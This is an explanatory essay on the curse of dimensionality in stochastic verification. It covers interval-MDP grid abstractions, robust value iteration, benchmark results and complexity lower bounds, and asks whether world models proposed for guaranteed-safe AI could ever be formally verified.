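# The curse of dimensionality in stochastic verification, and whether AI world models can be verified

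## How a grid turns a random system into a finite model that can be checked

Stochastic verification is the branch of formal methods (the mathematical checking of designs against precise requirements) that deals with systems subject to chance. It proves bounds on probabilities, for example that a vehicle has at least a 0.95 probability of reaching its destination without a collision. When a system's state consists of continuous quantities such as positions, speeds or temperatures, a standard technique is to divide the space of possible states into a grid of small boxes and reason about boxes instead of points. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of quantities, a problem called the curse of dimensionality.

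Control engineers have long faced this problem, and it has recently become relevant to AI safety. Several researchers have proposed that powerful AI systems should come with proven bounds on the probability that they cause harm, which a verifier would compute using a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts. Such a model could have thousands of variables, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can verify one that large. Much of the disagreement is about how the grid method works, including what information it stores and discards.

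### Random systems and their chances of success

The systems in question move in discrete steps, and one equation describes them:

x' = f(x, u, v)

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers that describe the system at one moment, and n is the state dimension. A controller chooses the input u. Theaggregate effect of chance is v, random noise drawn anew at each step, and x' is the state one step later. A policy is a rule that chooses u from the current state and the time.

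In 2008 Abate, Prandini and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, worked through a homely example. Two adjoining rooms each have a heater, only one heater can run at a time, and it is 6 °C outside. The state is the pair of temperatures, together with a note of which heater is on, so n = 2. A step lasts ten minutes, and over each step the temperature of the first room changes as follows:

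x₁' = x₁ + 0.022 (x₂ − x₁) + 0.0167 (6 − x₁) + 0.8 h + v

The term with x₂ is heat from the neighbouring room, the next is heat lost to the outside, h is 1 when the room's heater is on and 0 when it is off, and v is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a degree. With both rooms at 20 °C, an unheated room loses 0.23 degrees on average in ten minutes, while the first room gains 0.57 if its heater is on. A command to change heaters works with probability 0.8, and does nothing or puts the system into the wrong mode with probability 0.1 each. The policy has to keep both rooms between 17.5 and 22 °C for 600 minutes. Abate and colleagues computed the policy that makes success most likely and found starting temperatures from which it succeeds with probability at least 0.97. The probability is much lower for starting temperatures near the edge of the band.

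A heating system only has to stay in its comfort band, but a car that has to park must reach a target region without first entering an unsafe one. The probability of doing this within some number of steps H is called the reach-avoid probability. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2025), whose benchmarks include such a car, adds the usual condition that the system must not leave a bounded region of interest on the way. Safety alone can be expressed in the same terms, since the probability of staying in the comfort band is one minus the probability of leaving it.

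In principle, a backward calculation gives the answer. For the two rooms, with no steps left, the value of a state is 1 inside the band and 0 outside. With one step left, the value of a state inside the band is the average of those values over the states the next step may lead to, under the best available action. Sixty repetitions cover the 600 minutes. But the value is a function on a continuum of states, and it seldom has a formula. A programmer can lay a grid over the states and compute approximate values on it, but such numerical schemes often come without any guarantee of correctness (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021, *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*). Verification needs an abstraction, which is a finite model with a proved relation to the original system, so that bounds computed on the model also hold for the system.

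### Cells, intervals and the finite model

*Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2015) gives a complete account of how to build such an abstraction from intervals. The method first divides a bounded region of interest into cells, with κ cells along each axis. The comfort band is 4.5 degrees wide, so half-degree cells give nine for each room and 81 for the pair. Each cell becomes one state of the finite model. An extra state represents everything outside the region. A system that enters this state stays there, and the verifier counts it as a failure. The method classifies border cells conservatively, so a cell counts as part of the target only if it lies wholly inside the target, but as unsafe if any part of it touches the unsafe region.

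Then come the transitions, and with them a difficulty. The chance of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system stands. Take the cell from 20 to 20.5 °C in the example above, with the heating off and both rooms equally warm. From the cool edge of the cell, the next temperature falls between 19.5 and 20 °C with probability 0.69. From the warm edge the same probability is 0.15. No single number is right for the whole cell, so the verifier records both extremes:

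lower bound = minimum of T(t | x, u) over all points x in s

upper bound = maximum of T(t | x, u) over all points x in s

Here s is the cell the system leaves, t is the cell it enters, and T(t | x, u) is the probability of landing in t from point x under action u. For the two temperature cells, the interval is [0.15, 0.69].

The extremes can be hard to find. For Gaussian noise, there are exact formulas along a single axis. For several axes, a common shortcut is to multiply the one-axis minima, which gives a valid but looser lower bound. In one case study, Lahijanian and colleagues evaluated the extremes on a lattice of points 0.01 apart. This is accurate but not a strict proof, because the true extremes could lie between the points.

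Together, these intervals define an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for every state, action and successor, a lower and an upper bound on the transition probability. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the two bounds are equal. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) introduced the model in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* and proposed it for this kind of aggregation, where one state stands for many underlying states with different transition probabilities. Their journal article, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents the model as an efficiently solvable special case of decision problems with imprecise probabilities. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the methods to the problem of reaching a set of states, which is the form required for verification.

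### One step of robust value iteration

Many probability distributions fit inside the finite model's intervals. Robust value iteration runs the same backward calculation as before, now on cells, but at each step it assumes the worst distribution for the controller among those that respect the intervals and sum to one. The value of a cell is then a lower bound on the probability of success from any point in it.

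Suppose an action can move the system from one cell to any of three others, called good, middle and bad. The probability of success is 1 from anywhere in the good cell, exactly 0.5 from anywhere in the middle cell, and 0 from anywhere in the bad cell.

| Next cell | Value | Interval | Probability in the worst case | Probability in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | [0.6, 0.8] | 0.6 | 0.8 |
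| Middle | 0.5 | [0.1, 0.2] | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 0 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Expected value | | | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Every cell must receive at least its lower bound, which uses 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the probability and leaves 0.2 to assign. In the worst case, the remaining 0.2 goes to the bad cell, bringing it to its upper limit of 0.3, and the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.65. In the best case, it goes to the good cell, and the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.85.

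If the bad cell's upper limit had been 0.2, it could have taken only 0.1. The other 0.1 would have gone to the middle cell, and the worst case would have been 0.70. The verifier sorts the next cells by value and fills them from the lowest value up for the lower bound, or from the highest value down for the upper bound, so it doesn't need to search through the possible distributions.

When the controller has several actions, the verifier repeats the calculation for each and keeps the action with the best worst case. In a small example from Lahijanian and colleagues, one action leads straight to the target with a probability between 0.15 and 0.20, and another with a probability between 0.50 and 0.56. The verifier keeps the second, so the value of that state is 0.50. A very wide interval may weaken the guarantee only slightly if the other intervals from the same state are narrow, because the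 probabilities must sum to one. In the same example, a different state leads to this one with a probability between 0.05 and 1, and the only other outcome is staying put, with a probability of at most 0.05. The probability of moving to this state is therefore at least 0.95, and the guaranteed probability of reaching the target in two steps is 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475.

After H rounds, the verifier has a lower bound for every cell and a table of actions. It then runs the computation again with that table fixed, using the best case instead of the worst, to get an upper bound. To use the policy on the real system, a controller looks up the cell containing the current state and takes the action listed there.

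### Why the bound holds and why it is loose

The lower bound holds for the original system, by induction on the number of steps remaining. With no steps left, the claim is trivial. Suppose that the values for k − 1 remaining steps are true lower bounds at every point of every cell, and take any point x in a cell s with k steps remaining. The real system's distribution over the next cells from x fits inside the intervals, because the verifier took its minima and maxima over all points of s, including x. The true chance of success from x is at least the average of the next cells' values under that distribution. This average is at least the minimum over all distributions that fit the intervals, which is the value the verifier gave to s. Mathiesen and colleagues prove a theorem of this form, with upper as well as lower bounds, for a more compact relative of the IMDP. Such bounds are sound, meaning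 that they are certain to hold for the model from which they come, even if they are loose.

The argument allows the worst-case distribution to change each time the system returns to the same cell. This is necessary because the real system can enter the cell at different points, and its transition probabilities depend on where it enters. A model with a single unknown set of transition probabilities, fixed for the whole run, would not cover this behavior.

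Making the bounds sound also makes them conservative, which means there is a gap between each bound and the true probability. In the worked step, the calculation shows only that the true probability lies between 0.65 and 0.85. Part of the gap arises because a single bound applies to every point in a cell, so it must cover the worst one. Part of it arises because the calculation combines the minimum probability for one next cell with the maximum for another, even when they occur at opposite corners of s, so the worst-case distribution may not belong to any point in s.

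The caution also accumulates, because each step starts from the pessimistic values of the step before. Lahijanian and colleagues prove that if no transition interval is wider than ε and no cell has more than N successors, the gap between the lower and upper bounds after k steps is at most ε(N + N² + … + Nᵏ). With ε = 0.01 and N = 3, this limit is 0.03 after one step and 0.39 after three. After four it exceeds 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Real gaps can be much smaller, but they can still be large enough to make a correct guarantee of little use. In the car-parking benchmark that Mathiesen and colleagues ran, with two state variables, 1,600 cells and ten steps, a standard interval method gave a lower bound on the probability of success that averaged only 0.213 over the cells, and the upper bound averaged 0.53 higher.

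A poor lower bound is also not evidence that the system is dangerous. A search on a sound abstraction may find no satisfactory controller even when the original system has one. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for systems without noise, and it applies here as well.

Smaller cells narrow the transition intervals. If the verifier splits the cell from 20 to 20.5 °C down the middle, the cooler half has a transition interval to the old target cell of [0.46, 0.69] instead of [0.15, 0.69]. Lahijanian and colleagues use a procedure that sorts the cells into those that certainly meet the requirement, those that certainly fail it and those still in doubt, then refines the parts of the grid that contribute most to the doubt. In one test, they looked for the starting points from which a two-dimensional system would reach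 a destination with probability at least 0.9 while avoiding obstacles. The grid began with 16 cells and had 1,163 by the time the gap for every doubtful cell was below 0.05. Greater precision therefore requires more cells, and they warn that demanding ever smaller gaps can itself bring on the curse of dimensionality.

### World models and guaranteed safe AI

A world model is a mathematical model, written by hand or learned from data, that predicts how an environment responds to an agent's actions. The equation for the two rooms is a very small world model. The agent is the thermostat, its actions are the commands to the heaters, and the model gives the probabilities of the next temperatures.

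*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims to apply a similar approach to AI systems. Alessandro Abate, who worked on the heated-rooms example, is a co-author. The paper argues that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, for example, despite months of evaluation. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead come with a quantitative guarantee, built from three components. The world model predicts how events would unfold if the AI produced a particular output. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof, or some other quantitative assurance, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

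The grid method already has a small version of each of these. The equation x' = f(x, u, v) is the world model, the policy stands in for the AI system, the unsafe region and the tolerated probability of entering it are the specification, and robust value iteration serves as the verifier. One of the formalisms that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for specifications is probabilistic computation tree logic, a notation for requirements such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.9 without hitting an obstacle". Lahijanian and colleagues check their abstractions against requirements written in the same notation.

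Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. The low levels are various kinds of testing. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. They think strong guarantees require level 8 or above. Robust value iteration on a properly built IMDP would count as level 9. Their proposal does not depend on grids, though, and they place much of their hope for the verifier in AI systems that learn to prove theorems.

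Any verifier's guarantee applies to the model, so a sound bound may be wrong about the world if the model is mistaken. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to represent its own uncertainty. They calculate that if a policy provably satisfies the specification over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy should satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 0.90 for a hundred steps and ε = 0.001. Where accurate prediction is impossible, as with human behaviour, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification against each one. Intervals work the same way, since they replace an unknown probability with a range and the result must hold across the whole range.

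They do not ask for a complete model of the world. The right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI system will operate. But their examples are much more complex than two rooms and a thermostat. The world model for a self-driving car covers the vehicle's other components, the road users and objects around it, the weather and the preferences of the people involved. Other examples need a model of the human body or of the climate. For systems as complex as the world economy, they expect that people will have to use machine learning to build the model, since nobody could write a sufficiently accurate one by hand.

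The number of cells in such a model grows exponentially with the number of variables, because a grid with κ cells along each of n axes has κⁿ cells. With nine half-degree cells per room, two rooms need 81 cells and ten rooms need about 3.5 billion.

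## Why the cost grows exponentially, and the largest systems checked so far

Storing one value for each cell of the ten-room grid would take 28 gigabytes. The transition probabilities take far more space because the finite model needs a lower and an upper bound for every ordered pair of cells, and 3.5 billion cells form about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ such pairs. At eight bytes per number, the bounds for a single action would fill about 195 million terabytes.

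### How storage grows with each variable

An IMDP that stores both bounds for every pair of cells is called flat. With κⁿ cells and |A| actions, it holds

2 × κⁿ × κⁿ × |A| = 2κ²ⁿ|A| numbers.

Each additional variable multiplies this by κ². With 8 cells per axis the factor is 64, and with 100 it is 10,000.

Mathiesen and colleagues encountered this problem with two linear test systems, one with six variables and one with seven. Both had 8 cells per axis and no control inputs, which is equivalent to having one action.

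| Variables | Cells | Numbers to store | Memory at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,768 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 17 gigabytes |
| 6 | 262,144 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 terabytes |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 8.8 × 10¹² | 70.4 terabytes |
| 8 | 16,777,216 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4,504 terabytes |

The results for six and seven variables match the figures that Mathiesen and colleagues published. Their machine had 200 gigabytes of memory, which was not enough for IMPaCT, a tool that builds flat IMDPs, to handle either system. Computing time grows in much the same way, because each round of robust value iteration goes through every pair of cells.

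World models with thousands of variables are far beyond this method. Even with two cells per axis, a thousand variables give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, or about 10³⁰¹. But the formula only counts the cells in a flat grid, so on its own it doesn't rule out a better algorithm.

Tools can save memory by leaving out transitions that cannot happen in one step. Mathiesen's doctoral thesis, *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (2026), tested software on 35 published models. The largest had 42,634 states, three actions and 48 million possible transitions, less than 1% of what a full table would hold. But the number of possible transitions still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the noise can carry the system into m different cells along each axis, every cell has about mⁿ successors, and the whole model has about (κm)ⁿ transitions per action. With κ = 8 cells per axis and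 m = 3, each new variable multiplies storage by 24, compared with 64 for a full table, and seven variables need 73 gigabytes. Gaussian noise can in principle carry a system anywhere, so a tool that drops very unlikely transitions has to count them as failures to keep its lower bound sound.

### Why larger cells are not a way out

Larger cells reduce the memory needed but widen the transition intervals. With 4 cells per axis instead of 8, the full table for seven variables shrinks from 70.4 terabytes to 4.3 gigabytes. In the heated rooms, the interval for cooling into the next cell was [0.15, 0.69] with half-degree cells. With one-degree cells, it would run from almost 0 to about 0.8, which gives the verifier very little information.

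Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, measured the effect on a two-variable model of a wheeled robot. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success was 0.156 with 30 cells per axis and 0.048 with 75. The finer grid needed 34 times as much memory, close to the factor of 39 that the κ²ⁿ formula gives for a grid 2.5 times as fine in two dimensions. With seven variables, the same refinement would multiply flat storage by about 370,000.

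The improvement was uneven, and going from 45 to 60 cells per axis left the gap at 0.064. Mathiesen and colleagues attribute similar small setbacks in their own tests to grid lines that don't match the edges of the target and unsafe regions. In long runs of the car-parking benchmark with their more compact model, however, the gap shrank fairly regularly as κ increased. After 100 steps, the average gap was 0.0204 with 50 cells per axis, 0.0107 with 100 and 0.0014 with 600, which is roughly inversely proportional to κ. Where this pattern holds, halving the gap means doubling κ, which multiplies flat storage by 4ⁿ, or 16 for two variables and 16,384 for seven.

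The gap also tends to widen as the number of variables rises, even if the cells stay the same size. Gracia and Lahijanian checked a fixed temperature controller for two, three and four rooms over 15 steps, with 12 cells per axis. The average gap for the interval model was 0.031 for two rooms, 0.066 for three and 0.150 for four. If this gap were also inversely proportional to κ, reducing it to 0.031 for four rooms would take about 58 cells per axis, or 11 million cells in total instead of 20,736. A new variable can therefore increase the computation by much more than a factor of κ², because the verifier also has to increase κ to keep the same precision.

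Longer runs don't always make the bounds worse. In the car-parking tests, the gap first grew with the number of steps and then shrank, presumably because almost every run had by then either parked or failed. A requirement to stay safe throughout has no such end point, so the worst case can widen the gap with each further step.

### What better engineering can save

Graphics processors (GPUs) suit robust value iteration because they can update every cell independently. IntervalMDP.jl, a software package Mathiesen developed with Morteza Lahijanian and Luca Laurenti, also divides up the work within each update. It sorts the next cells by value with a parallel algorithm, then uses running totals to find how much probability each one receives. On the 42,634-state model, 200 steps took 30 seconds on a GPU, compared with 372 seconds on an ordinary processor and 1,235 seconds with PRISM, an established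 model checker. IMPaCT can also run on GPUs, and it both builds and solves the model in parallel.

These large gains only change the constant in front of the exponential. The GPU was 41 times as fast as PRISM, but adding one variable makes a full table with 8 cells per axis 64 times larger. A machine with F times the capacity can handle log F / (2 log κ) more variables, so with κ = 8, a thousandfold improvement adds fewer than two. GPUs also usually have less memory than ordinary processors can use, which Mathiesen identifies as a remaining limit on very large models.

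*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called AMYTISS that can work without the stored table. It builds ordinary Markov decision processes and calculates each transition probability when needed. Memory use then depends mainly on the κⁿ values of the cells, so the exponent falls from 2n to n. For seven variables with 8 cells per axis, those values take only 17 megabytes. This takes longer, because the tool must recalculate the probabilities at every step, and a full set still has κ²ⁿ of them. At a billion probabilities per second, one step would take 73 minutes with seven variables and about 78 hours with eight.

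Lahijanian and colleagues used adaptive refinement in their two-dimensional test. How much it reduces the number of cells depends on where the doubtful cells are. If they lie along a boundary between states that meet the requirement and states that fail it, that boundary generally has n − 1 dimensions, and the number of small cells needed to cover it is proportional to κⁿ⁻¹. Refinement would then reduce the number of cells about as much as removing one variable. The reduction can be larger if the doubtful cells are confined to a small part of the state space, but in the worst case the number of cells still grows exponentially with n.

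Another option is to replace the interval model with one that gives tighter bounds on the same grid. An IMDP bounds the probability of each next cell separately, which discards information about groups of cells. In one of Gracia and Lahijanian's examples, the noise falls into five equally likely ranges, each of which leads to a region that straddles two neighbouring cells. No single cell is guaranteed any probability, so every lower bound is 0. The worst-case distribution can therefore assign zero probability to both of the last two cells, although the real system lands in one of them at least a fifth of the time. Gracia and Lahijanian's set-valued model assigns a fifth of the probability to each pair of cells, and only the split within each pair can vary. The verifier finds the worst case by taking the lower value in each pair and averaging the five results.

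For four rooms, this reduced the average gap from 0.150 to 0.021. For the wheeled robot, a set-valued model with 45 cells per axis gave tighter bounds than an interval model with 75, and used about a thirteenth of the memory. Tighter models therefore make a smaller κ acceptable. This helps more than a faster computer because κ is the base of the exponential, so the reduction grows with every variable. But n remains in the exponent. The set-valued model also stores overlapping groups of cells, and the number of noise ranges in the tests rose from 17 for two rooms to 257 for four. The set-valued model used half as much memory as the interval model with two rooms, but 2.7 times as much with four. Factored models reduce memory use much more by storing bounds for each variable separately, although they rely on assumptions about the noise.

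### The systems that tools can handle in practice

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition between verification tools. The 2025 report on its stochastic category lists twelve established benchmarks, half of which have only one or two continuous variables.

| Benchmark | Continuous variables | Versions that grid tools ran in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator chain | 50 | Two variables |
| Water sewage facility | 11 | None |
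| Building automation | 7 | One, four and seven variables |
| Autonomous vehicle | 7 | Three and seven variables |
| Patrol robot | 4 | Two variables |
| Automated anaesthesia | 3 | Three variables |
| Six others | 1 or 2 | Van der Pol oscillator and package delivery, both with two variables |

Abate and colleagues created reduced versions of three benchmarks because tools that divide up the state space often struggle with the originals. The reduced patrol robot has only a position, given by two variables, the reduced vehicle has a position and an orientation, and the reduced building is a single room. Even these versions can require a lot of memory. For the robot, IMPaCT also laid a grid over the two control inputs, which produced 441 actions, and the transition matrices took 8.84 gigabytes. The number of actions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, just as the number of cells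 does with the number of variables.

IntervalMDP.jl attempted both seven-variable benchmarks at full size, using factored storage. For the vehicle, it used five to seven cells per axis, or 157,500 cells in total. Constructing the model took more than five hours and computing the policy took another 25. The guaranteed probability of reaching the target was zero, because no cell was small enough to fit inside the target region and the verifier could therefore never confirm that the vehicle had arrived. The building task was to keep one room within half a degree of 20 °C for six steps. Its grid had 4.9 million cells, and a flat model of it would have needed about 3,000 terabytes. The lower bound on the probability of success was below 10⁻¹⁰ everywhere, and the upper bound was close to 1.

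Smaller systems can have weak bounds too. IntervalMDP.jl gave an average lower bound of 0.34 and an average gap of 0.66 on the three-variable anaesthesia benchmark, with 4,800 cells. On the four-variable building, with 1,225 cells, the average lower bound was 0.06.

Grid methods can still sometimes handle seven variables. Mathiesen and colleagues used their factored model to obtain an average lower bound of 0.952 for the seven-variable linear system from the storage calculation above. This system, which has no control inputs and independent noise in each variable, is about the largest for which a general-purpose grid method has produced a useful bound. The tool SySCoRe obtained a peak probability of about 0.97 on the seven-variable building, but it compressed the system to two variables before laying the grid.

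The two benchmarks with more than seven variables don't show that grids can handle that many. The tools that have analysed the sewage facility use simulation or symbolic calculation, and the version in the 2025 report has only one random variable. The integrator chain has 50 variables, each of which accumulates the ones after it, as position accumulates velocity and velocity accumulates acceleration. But in 2025, IMPaCT ran only a two-variable chain, and PRoTECT, which searches for barrier certificates instead of using a grid, ran a three-variable one.

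Even a result for the full chain would not generalize far, because the chain has an unusually simple structure. Its equations are linear, so with Gaussian noise and a fixed sequence of inputs, the state at every later step has a Gaussian distribution. Fifty averages and a 50 × 50 table of covariances describe that distribution exactly. To bound the probability of leaving a box within five steps, a verifier can calculate the chance that each variable is out of range at each step and add up the 250 results. The bound may be loose, but it requires no grid, and the number of terms grows only in proportion to the number of variables. This shortcut generally fails for nonlinear systems, because a nonlinear step can turn a Gaussian distribution into one with no such compact description.

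The stochastic category's latest results seem to be from 2025. The category did not run in 2024, and there appears to be no 2026 report for it, although EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), which collects that year's papers, covers other parts of the competition. PRoTECT competed in the 2026 nonlinear dynamics category, according to that category's *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026). In June 2026, Mathiesen still considered memory a major obstacle to the wider use of interval methods.

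## The case that rich world models are beyond exhaustive checking

Sceptics about verifying world models have a better argument than the failure of grid methods beyond about seven variables, which could mean only that grids are a poor tool. Some of the computation is unavoidable with any algorithm, and learned world models are far larger than anything in the benchmarks above.

### A lower bound for every algorithm

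In *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) studied controlled random systems whose state has n variables and whose control input has m, all scaled between 0 and 1. Each combination of state and input has a cost, and a discount factor α, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs. The task is to compute the lowest expected total cost from every starting state, to within an error ε.

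The algorithm has no formula for the system. It can only choose a state x, an input u and a possible next state y, and ask for the cost and for the probability density of moving from x to y under u. Both are Lipschitz continuous, which means that they cannot change faster than a fixed rate as x, u and y vary. The algorithm can do exact arithmetic and can choose each query in the light of earlier answers. Even so, for the hardest systems the number of queries is at least proportional to

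(1 / ((1 − α)ε))²ⁿ⁺ᵐ

The exponent counts the coordinates of y, x and u. Fixing the policy in advance leaves no input to choose, so the exponent falls to 2n. Halving the permitted error then multiplies the minimum number of queries by 4ⁿ, or 16,384 for seven variables. Flat storage grew by the same factor when the gap between the bounds was inversely proportional to κ. The factors match because suitable grid methods reach this lower bound up to a constant factor, so no other algorithm of the same kind can have a better rate of growth on this class of problems.

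The proof relies on changes to a system that an algorithm can miss. It starts with a system that jumps to a uniformly random state at every step, whatever the controller does, and whose cost is the value of its first variable. Suppose the combinations of next state y, current state x and input u are divided into cubes of side δ, and an algorithm makes at most a quarter as many queries as there are cubes. Then for at least half of the boxes that x can lie in, some input leaves at least half of the boxes for y unexamined. In those unexamined boxes, an adversary could raise the density slightly for low-cost next states and lower it by the same amount for high-cost ones.

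The altered system still satisfies the Lipschitz condition and gives the same answer to every query, so the algorithm returns the same result for both systems. But their true costs differ by an amount proportional to δ/(1 − α). If that difference is more than 2ε, the result is off by more than ε for at least one of them. The algorithm therefore needs cubes with sides no longer than about (1 − α)ε, and it has to query points in a good share of them. An adversary could hide transitions into an unsafe region in the same way, so the argument is also relevant to safety probabilities.

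The theorem is weaker than it may look when n is large. Chow and Tsitsiklis let the constant of proportionality depend on n, and in their proof it gets worse as n grows. Their bound therefore shows how the number of queries rises with precision for a given number of variables, but it can't be used to calculate how many queries a thousand variables would need at an error of 0.01. They also expected a lower exponent for smoother functions. Their 2007 correction, *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”*, withdrew a short argument that finding a near-optimal policy takes as many queries as computing the values, although they still thought the claim was probably true. The correction doesn't affect the bound on computing values, which is the verifier's task.

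### Rust's random algorithm and Bray's reply

The adversary has to know which points the algorithm will evaluate, which suggests choosing them at random. Randomness does help with the related problem of averaging a function over a d-dimensional cube. If the function has r derivatives, deterministic methods need a number of evaluations proportional to (1/ε)^(d/r) in the worst case for an error of ε. Monte Carlo integration, which averages the function's values at random points, needs a number proportional to 1/ε² in any dimension. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 in seven dimensions with one derivative takes 10¹⁴ evaluations with deterministic methods and 10,000 with Monte Carlo.

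In *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (1997), the economist John Rust extended this to decision problems with continuous states but finitely many actions, such as when to retire or when to replace a machine. The two heated rooms are also of this type. The algorithm draws N random states once and computes the value of each from a weighted average of the values of the others, with the transition densities as weights. The same formula then gives the value of any other state, so the algorithm needs no grid or interpolation. The expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the dimension enters the bound directly only through a factor that grows linearly. Rust noted that randomization could not break the curse for general problems with continuous actions, because these include nonlinear optimization, for which Yudin and Nemirovsky had already proved that randomization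 does not remove it.

But the error bound also depends on how sharply the transition density can change, and this turned out to be a severe restriction. Bray (2022), in *A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"*, showed that Rust's algorithm avoids the curse only when all but a vanishingly small fraction of the state variables behave almost like independent, uniform random numbers.

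Suppose we can tell from the current state which half of its range a variable will fall in next. This doubles the density in that half. Ten such variables multiply the density by 1,024, and a thousand multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Roughly, the number of samples stays manageable only if the peak density grows no faster than some power of the number of variables. If that power is the cube, at most about 30 of 1,000 variables can be this predictable.

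The heated rooms are even more predictable. After ten minutes, a room's temperature is very likely to be within half a degree of its expected value, a one-degree range in a comfort band of 4.5 degrees. About one uniformly drawn sample in 20 lands where the next state is likely to be with two rooms, but only about one in 3.4 million does with ten, so nearly all the samples are useless.

Drawing the samples from another fixed distribution doesn't solve the problem. Bray (2021) proved in an online appendix, *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density*, that the number of variables that meaningfully depend on the previous state or action can still grow no faster than the logarithm of the total number of variables. Most variables in a physical environment, such as positions, speeds and temperatures, depend heavily on their previous values. Rust's theorem is correct, but it covers very few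 of the systems anyone would want to verify. Bray's result is only about this algorithm, though. Other uses of sampling answer narrower questions, such as how often a given policy fails from a given starting point.

### What a worst case leaves open

A worst-case bound means that some systems in a class take a lot of computation to analyse, but a particular system may be easy. The 50-variable integrator chain, for example, has linear equations, so a short calculation can replace the grid.

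Gorodetsky, Karaman and Marzouk (2016), in *High-Dimensional Stochastic Optimal Control using Continuous Tensor Decompositions*, used a less obvious kind of structure. They stored the value function in a compressed form built from functions of one variable. The number of these functions depends on the value function's rank, which is low when the variables interact in simple ways. The running time grows only polynomially with the dimension and the rank. For a simulated aircraft landing on a perch, a problem with seven state variables, the controller took up about one megabyte, and they estimated that a full table would have needed 20 terabytes. They also used the method to compute a controller that flew a quadcopter through a small window.

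If the value function has no low-rank structure, the computation the method requires grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for a grid. The method also produces an approximation that converges to the right answer under certain assumptions, not a sound bound. Still, the example shows that the number of variables alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

Access to the model's formula may also help. Chow and Tsitsiklis's argument depends on the algorithm having only the values it queries, while the verifier of a world model would normally have its equations or the weights of its neural network. Someone who can read the equation for the heated rooms knows that the density has no hidden bumps between two sampled points.

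### Short descriptions of very large models

Some models are intractable even with full access to their description. A model with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states, but the rules for how each variable changes may fit on a page. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether some policy for such a model reaches its goal with at least a given probability, which means the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably require exponential time, so no algorithm can handle every model of this kind in polynomial time. The difficulty arises because the description is so much shorter than a list of the states. Rust notes that several algorithms solve a finite Markov decision process in time polynomial in the number of its states and actions, but here the number of states is exponential in n.

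The result is about unrestricted planning, and verification is often easier. If the run has only a moderate number of steps, Littman's problem becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In 1998 Littman, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed that evaluating a compactly written policy that may run indefinitely is also PSPACE-complete. Complexity theorists expect PSPACE-complete problems to take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved this. The unconditional result therefore applies to finding a policy for long runs, while the case against checking a given policy depends on this very widely held assumption.

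Another assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has turned out to be false. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a faster algorithm that an AI model had found. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as 2 to a power proportional to n log log n / √(log n). This exponent is eventually smaller than cn for every c > 0. Littman's result is not affected, because EXPTIME-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis. Neither is the bound of Chow and Tsitsiklis, which comes from counting queries.

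The refutation does remove part of the case against verifying neural networks, including learned world models. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies ReLU networks, a common type that computes a different linear formula on each of many regions of its input space. The basic problem is to decide whether a network's output is ever positive, which could represent a prediction of danger. A simple method checks every region. A network with d inputs and a single hidden layer of w units has up to about wᵈ regions, or 10¹⁴ for seven inputs and 100 units.

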